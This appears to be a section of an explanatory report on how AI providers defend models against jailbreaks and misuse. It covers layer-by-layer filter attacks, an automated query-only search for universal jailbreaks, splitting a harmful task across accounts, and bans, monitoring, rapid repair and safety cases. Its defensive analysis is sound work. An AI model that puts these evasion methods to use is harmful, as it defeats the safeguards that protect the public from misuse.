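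These hours can't be compared directly with those from Anthropic's bounty. AISI reports the working time of its own specialists. The 30 hours for the high-risk attack on Anthropic's final system cover only the participant who found it, not those who found nothing. AISI also aims for a high success rate across harmful requests, while the bounty set eight questions.

Protection varies by subject, even within one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the head of AISI's red team says one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A provider may run its expensive filters on only one subject. Biology is also easier to defend than some other fields because fewer ordinary users need the information the filters block.

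AISI found similar differences between companies. Simple, widely known jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. The institute doesn't name the systems, so a customer can't use the results to choose a provider.

More capable models were not clearly harder to attack. In a public competition, GPQA scores explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in models' resistance to attacks ($R^2=0.097$). AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences. Greater ability can even help an attacker, for example if the model can process a language that its filter can't. The theoretical results on weak filters predict the same problem.

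UK AISI later tested biological safeguards jointly with OpenAI and Anthropic and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. In February 2026, it announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Automation could make hours of expert work a less useful measure of safeguard strength, because a program can keep trying without an expert.

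### What a refusal reveals

McKenzie and colleagues show that layered safeguards are weaker if an attacker can work on each layer separately. Their attack on an open test system succeeded on 71 per cent of harmful requests when they could tell which layer had blocked a prompt, and on 33 per cent when they prepared the attack on a substitute system. Their recommendations therefore aim to hide which layer blocked a prompt.

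They advise providers to make every refusal look the same, whether from the model or a filter. For instance, a provider could have the model write the refusal when a filter blocks a request. At the time of their tests, Anthropic's API responses showed which component had blocked a prompt, and an attacker could work out the same for GPT-5 from a series of requests.

Response times can reveal the same thing, because a request that the input filter blocks usually gets a faster reply. McKenzie and colleagues suggest running blocked requests through all the remaining stages. This would add little computation for a system that blocks only 0.05 per cent of its traffic. A delay can also reveal that a cascade has sent a request for a second check. To hide this, the provider would have to delay other replies too, or run the second check on every request, which would take more computation.

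Uniform refusals would also deprive honest developers of useful error codes. A provider could send detailed codes only to customers it has vetted, or send them after a delay. But an attacker may use a vetted customer's account, and a delay only slows the attacker's search.

Attacks prepared on substitute systems are harder to prevent. McKenzie and colleagues recommend that providers restrict access to their filters and avoid releasing closely related ones as open models or separate moderation services. They also suggest building filters from private models or training them on private data, so an attacker's substitute resembles them less. Anthropic's probe has an advantage here because it reads the internal activity of a model whose weights outsiders don't have.

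## What does security in deployment require beyond blocking prompts?

An attacker who can keep trying will eventually get past almost any filter. If each attempt independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 4.9 per cent in 50 attempts and 63 per cent in 1,000. A provider can improve the filter to lower the chance of success per attempt, or limit how many attempts an attacker gets.

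### Bans and the price of an account

Account bans limit attempts. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and $b$ the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. An attacker who fails but avoids a ban is back where they started, so the chance $P$ of succeeding before a ban satisfies

$$P=p+(1-p)(1-b)P,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad P=\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-b)}.$$

If $p$ is 0.1 per cent and $b$ is 5 per cent, the attacker has about a 2 per cent chance per account. The table shows how this changes with the ban rate.

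| Chance of a ban after each failure | Average attempts per account | Chance of success per account | Average accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 5% | 20 | 2.0% | 51 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.5% | 201 |

The attacker needs about 1,000 attempts on average in every row, and bans change only how many accounts those attempts use up. Creating 51 accounts is a nuisance if each takes a minute, but a serious obstacle if each requires a different person's passport.

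The calculation holds $p$ constant, but attackers improve with practice. If $p$ rises to 1 per cent, the chance of success per account is 17 per cent and the attacker needs only about six accounts. Someone who already has a universal jailbreak rarely fails, so banning people for failed attempts hardly affects them.

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated search whose only feedback is whether the filter blocked each prompt. The search found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries and $330, and one for GPT-5's input filter with about 800,000 queries and $210.

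AISI ran the search on accounts exempt from bans, and notes that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account banned. If Anthropic's filter had flagged half of the 660,000 queries, and each flag had carried a 5 per cent risk of a ban, the search would have used up about 16,500 accounts. Even at one dollar each, the accounts would have cost 50 times as much as the queries.

Strict bans also affect honest customers. Anthropic measured a mistaken refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on live traffic. At that rate, a customer who sends 10,000 requests a year would be wrongly flagged about five times. If each flag carried a 5 per cent risk of a ban, the customer would have a 22 per cent chance of losing the account within a year. A provider can avoid this by banning only after repeated flags, as OpenAI does, but attackers then get more attempts per account.

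### Monitoring across accounts

A provider that can tell which accounts belong to the same attack can count all their attempts together. It may also recognise a harmful task split into harmless-looking parts. *Stateful* monitoring keeps a record of earlier requests for this purpose, whereas an ordinary filter judges each conversation separately. An early test set for such monitors, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), uses questions that strong models refuse and weak uncensored models can't answer, so an attacker has a reason to seek the strong model's help one piece at a time.

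*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, against 30 targets. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that looks for misuse across accounts while requests are still coming in. It gives each request a suspicion score, then adds it to the group of earlier conversations, drawn from all accounts, with the most similar content. Once a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model evaluates its most suspicious conversations together and either allows or refuses the request. The monitor added negligible delay to about 99 per cent of requests.

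The researchers hid simulated attacks in ordinary traffic. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 to 1, the stateful monitor caught 81 to 87 per cent of attacks and interrupted 2.4 to 3.1 per cent of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75 per cent at a similar false-alarm rate. At 100 to 1, the stateful monitor caught 65.8 per cent and the standard one 55 per cent, with both interrupting 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations.

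These results probably overstate the monitor's performance. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests, but that stops the attack only if the provider also acts against the other accounts used in the attack. Real traffic also contains far fewer attacks than one conversation in 100. A false-alarm rate of 1.47 per cent is about 29 times the refusal rate Anthropic measured for its own filter, so a provider could use such a monitor to select cases for review but hardly to block them automatically.

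Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that an attacker could spread related requests over several groups by changing the vocabulary, so the researchers changed the design to compare neighbouring groups. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks it was not built to detect, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt under different accounts. Brown and colleagues say that an attacker who works hard at disguise can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

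Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Three accounts might each request one harmless part of a harmful whole. They may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the answers on a private computer. The provider's records are identical in both cases, so it cannot use them to tell the two apart.

The provider can still use a statistical difference between honest and malicious requests. If honest people usually request these parts from long-standing accounts, it can treat requests from new accounts with suspicion. This doesn't work if many honest requests also come from new accounts. Sun and colleagues prove that it also fails if the attacker can retry often enough, no matter which low rate of false refusals the provider accepts.

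One study tested ten monitoring policies on 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. Each policy was allowed to refuse at most 1 per cent of the harmless requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated traffic. None stopped the attacks within these limits. In one comparison, an attacker with a fixed plan succeeded 47.2 per cent of the time, while one that learned from refusals succeeded 99.4 per cent.

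The two studies differ mainly in their harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues used general programming and web-browsing sessions, which seldom resemble parts of an attack. Sun and colleagues matched each part of an attack with honest requests for the same thing. Cross-account monitoring is therefore likely to work best where few honest users need what the attacker needs. Sun and colleagues also assume that the attacker can always get new accounts that the provider can't connect to the old ones, though identity checks can make this harder.

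### Identity checks and limits on feedback

Sun and colleagues say that measures that could restore a useful defence include reliably linking a user's accounts and making new identities harder or more expensive to obtain. A provider could require an official login to open an account, so that a banned user would need another person's identity to return. But an attacker can still buy or steal accounts, and a provider whose customers run their own chatbots often knows the company but not the person typing.

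Identity checks might also have limited the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which affected US citizens solely because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreign nationals.

Such checks deny access to honest users without suitable documents, and prevent those who have them from asking a sensitive medical or legal question anonymously. Monitoring across accounts reduces privacy further, because the provider has to keep conversations and compare them with other users' conversations. Keeping them for a shorter time protects privacy, but an attacker can then wait until the earlier parts of a task have been deleted. A provider could reduce the intrusion by requiring identification only for the functions that could do the most harm.

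Limits on feedback affect honest users less. The provider can hide confidence scores and make all refusals look alike, as McKenzie and colleagues recommend. But users must still be able to see whether they got an answer, and AISI's search needed no other information. The provider can only limit how often they get that information. At 1,000 requests a day, a search of 660,000 queries would take one account nearly two years. With 660 accounts it would take a day, so the effectiveness of a rate limit also depends on how hard it is to open accounts.

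When Anthropic's new cyber filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notification and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to The Decoder. Honest programmers still get some help, and an attacker who triggers the filter reaches only a weaker model. But the notification also shows the attacker that the prompt was blocked, which is the only feedback an automated search needs.

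### Bounties and rapid repair

Outsiders who find jailbreaks can also help the provider by reporting them. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and The Decoder reports that it is setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. Bounty programmes compete with other buyers for jailbreaks, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) suggests that a provider should also buy them on black markets once the price falls to what an amateur attacker might pay.

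A report helps only if the provider can repair the safeguard before many people use the method. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed making fast repair the main defence, because providers had repeatedly failed to build filters that withstood new attacks. In this method, a language model takes one or a few examples of a new jailbreak and writes up to 1,000 variants in the same style, each aimed at a different harmful request. The provider then uses the variants, along with harmless prompts, to update its input filter.

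The researchers tried five kinds of update on six known jailbreak strategies and three models. Retraining the filter worked best. With one example of each strategy, retraining cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new prompts of the same type, and more than 15 on modified versions of the strategies. Retraining without the artificial variants left an average success rate of 12 per cent across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3 per cent with them.

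In another method, a language model wrote text patterns for the filter to search for. This worked well on prompts of the same type but much less well on modified ones, another example of the generalisation gap.

The test was easier than real use in several ways. Peng and colleagues chose the modified attacks in advance, so nobody searched for a weakness in the updated filter. They assumed that the provider could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, although the most dangerous attackers have good reason to hide theirs. They also measured false refusals on the same kind of ordinary chats used in training, so they probably underestimated how often the filter would refuse harmless requests elsewhere. They warn that an attacker who knows the method may be able to exploit it, and that repairing the filter after an attack is too late if a single answer can do great harm.

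No later study appears to have tested the method against attackers who adapt to it. The closest evidence from a deployed system is the repair of Fable 5. Its new filter stopped the reported technique but also blocked harmless programming work more often. Requests to repair code resemble this attack far more closely than ordinary chats do, so a test on ordinary chats would not have revealed the problem.

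AISI's search poses another problem for rapid repair. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed specific countermeasures, but AISI warns that better filters alone may not be enough, because an attacker can run the same general procedure again on the repaired filter. AISI instead recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. This would make the search easier to stop than the jailbreak it produces, since hundreds of thousands of similar queries are hard to hide.

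### Access tiers

A provider can also apply different safeguards to different customers. Anthropic does this with the public Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, and likewise with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI reserves GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions for selected users.

Vetting customers for a tier gives the provider information that their prompts don't contain, such as their employer and project. If one applicant in 10,000 is malicious, and vetting rejects 90 per cent of malicious applicants and 5 per cent of honest ones, only about one approved customer in 95,000 is malicious. But that customer faces weaker filters than the public does, and an approved account is worth more to a thief.

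The public version is only as safe as its filters, because the model behind them still has the abilities that the provider reserves for approved customers. Anthropic maintains that the June 2026 bypass did not unlock these abilities in Fable 5, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). A provider could remove this risk by giving the public a weaker model, but public users would then lose the stronger model's help with unrelated work.

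Tiered access puts most of the burden on legitimate users who don't qualify for approval. When Mythos 5 returned, only a group of US organisations could use it, and The Decoder reported that it was unclear whether the EU would be included. Large companies can handle an application process more easily than a volunteer who maintains widely used free software, though both need to find the flaws in their code.

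Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, criticizes the restrictions on Fable 5 more strongly. Anthropic showed her the government's report on the bypass. In her account, which Willison quotes, the requests that worked were ordinary defensive ones, like those a programmer makes to fix faulty code and check the fix. She argues that a provider can't remove the model's ability to answer such requests without making it worse at fixing bugs. The extra false alarms from Anthropic's new filter support her point, although they don't show how much protection the filter added.

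*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends access programmes for vetted scientists, with additional oversight wherever a provider relaxes the model's restrictions. It also recommends that providers report results, including false alarms, separately for each version they offer. Otherwise, a single figure for "the model" could describe a version that most customers never use.

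### How a provider could justify its safeguards

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A provider can argue either that its model isn't capable of giving dangerous help, or that its safeguards keep the risk low even though the model is capable.

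Clymer and colleagues work out the second kind for a hypothetical provider. They follow the five steps in UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the first of which is to state whom the safeguards must stop and from doing what. In their example, the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The provider must show that its model adds less than a stated amount to the expected damage.

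The provider first hires skilled testers and records how long each one takes to get answers to a realistic set of harmful requests. It measures the effect of bans separately, since testers who keep losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Testers in the main group keep their accounts, but when a ban would have occurred, the provider tells them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. It sets the size of the penalty by measuring how long a second group takes to get around the identity checks.

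The next step converts these times into risk. Let $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ be the chance that an attacker who invests time $t$ succeeds with an unprotected model, and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ the same chance with safeguards. If the attacker makes $Q$ harmful requests a day, and getting answers to $r$ of them takes an extra $E(r)$ days, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q+E(r)\big)=p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q).$$

The safeguards delay the attacker without changing what the answers are worth. Expected yearly damage is

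$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ is the damage from each success, and $f_T$ describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. For example, a project might need 100 answers at five a day, or 20 days. If the safeguards add 40 days, an attacker needs 60 days to get equally far. If 30 per cent of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 6 per cent for 60, the safeguards stop four-fifths of those who would otherwise have got that far.

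A universal jailbreak changes this result, because the attacker has to find it only once and can then use it for all 100 requests. An expert took more than seven hours to break the later of the two systems in UK AISI's comparison. Adding seven hours to a 20-day project would discourage almost nobody. A novice would probably need far longer to find such a jailbreak alone, so the safety case depends largely on whether novices can get one from somebody else and how long it keeps working.

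Clymer and colleagues want providers to keep testing their safeguards for as long as the model is available, with testers also looking for jailbreaks that others have published or put up for sale. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the provider has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, but the risk took three months to exceed the limit, so responding within a month was fast enough. However, the researchers chose the simulation's inputs for illustration, and they concede that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or happen within days.

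The month also starts only when the provider notices the problem. Someone who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret could use it for much longer, unless monitoring detects the use or the provider's own testers find the same method.

Fable 5 gives an idea of how long real responses take. Anthropic said it received the government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, and a program Willison was running lost access to the model at 9:59 pm, so complete withdrawal took less than five hours. The repaired service returned nearly three weeks later. A provider that promises a quick response should say whether it means withdrawal or repair, because withdrawal stops the harm but also cuts off every customer.

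A convincing safety case needs adaptive tests of the whole service, including bans and monitoring. GovAI's report notes that current evaluations focus on the model's own safeguards and largely leave out access controls and monitoring after release. The provider also has to repeat the tests with each new version, because earlier results can't be assumed to hold. In Franco's comparison of Claude models, the attack success rate tripled after a minor update.

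The result will still be uncertain, because nobody knows precisely how many people would attempt such an attack or how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. The main benefit of such a model is that outsiders can see which assumptions the provider relies on and argue about them.

### Legal duties and outside scrutiny

According to GovAI's report, there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. The law doesn't settle the question for misuse in general either. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, adds that safeguards should be sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaks. Since August 2026,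 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, for instance by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself or imposing fines. But the Code sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently robust", so a provider still has to explain why its safeguards are good enough.

The US government acted against Fable 5 without any published standard for safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of US export-control powers of this kind. Anthropic said at the time that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A common scale for jailbreak severity, like the one Anthropic is drafting with other companies, might have made it easier to settle whether the bypass justified a worldwide suspension. But companies that write the scale themselves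 have an interest in setting a high bar for intervention.

Outsiders can't easily check either side's claims, because publishing a jailbreak also helps attackers. AISI therefore informed Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing, and withheld the attack text, the code and some details of the method. Even with AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the search. AISI published the number of queries, the cost and the success rates, enough for customers and regulators to understand how serious the weakness was. Providers could similarly let vetted testers report on their bans and monitoring without revealing the rules that trigger them.

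### Models outside the provider's control

None of these measures applies to a model whose weights anyone can download. Its users can run it on their own computers, where the provider cannot ban accounts or search logs. UK AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

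For cyber misuse, a provider's safeguards may therefore delay attackers' access to a given level of ability by only about half a year. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to find and repair flaws, which is a reason to give them early access through a restricted tier. Attackers can also combine open and closed models. In tests by Brown and colleagues, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved no difficult hacking exercises alone, but solved 37 to 40 per cent of them when it directed several copies of the closed model GPT-5.2. An attacker with a good open model can therefore gain a lot from also using a closed one, and the closed model's provider then has a chance to notice.

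Open models also affect what a provider can prove with a safety case. Clymer and colleagues measure the damage a provider's model would add to what attackers could do without it. As open models improve, attackers can do more without the provider's model, so this added damage may shrink. The provider could then stay within its limit on added damage more easily, even while the total danger grows. To reduce that danger, governments and companies have to make the targets harder to attack, for example by repairing flaws in the software that runs power grids and hospitals.
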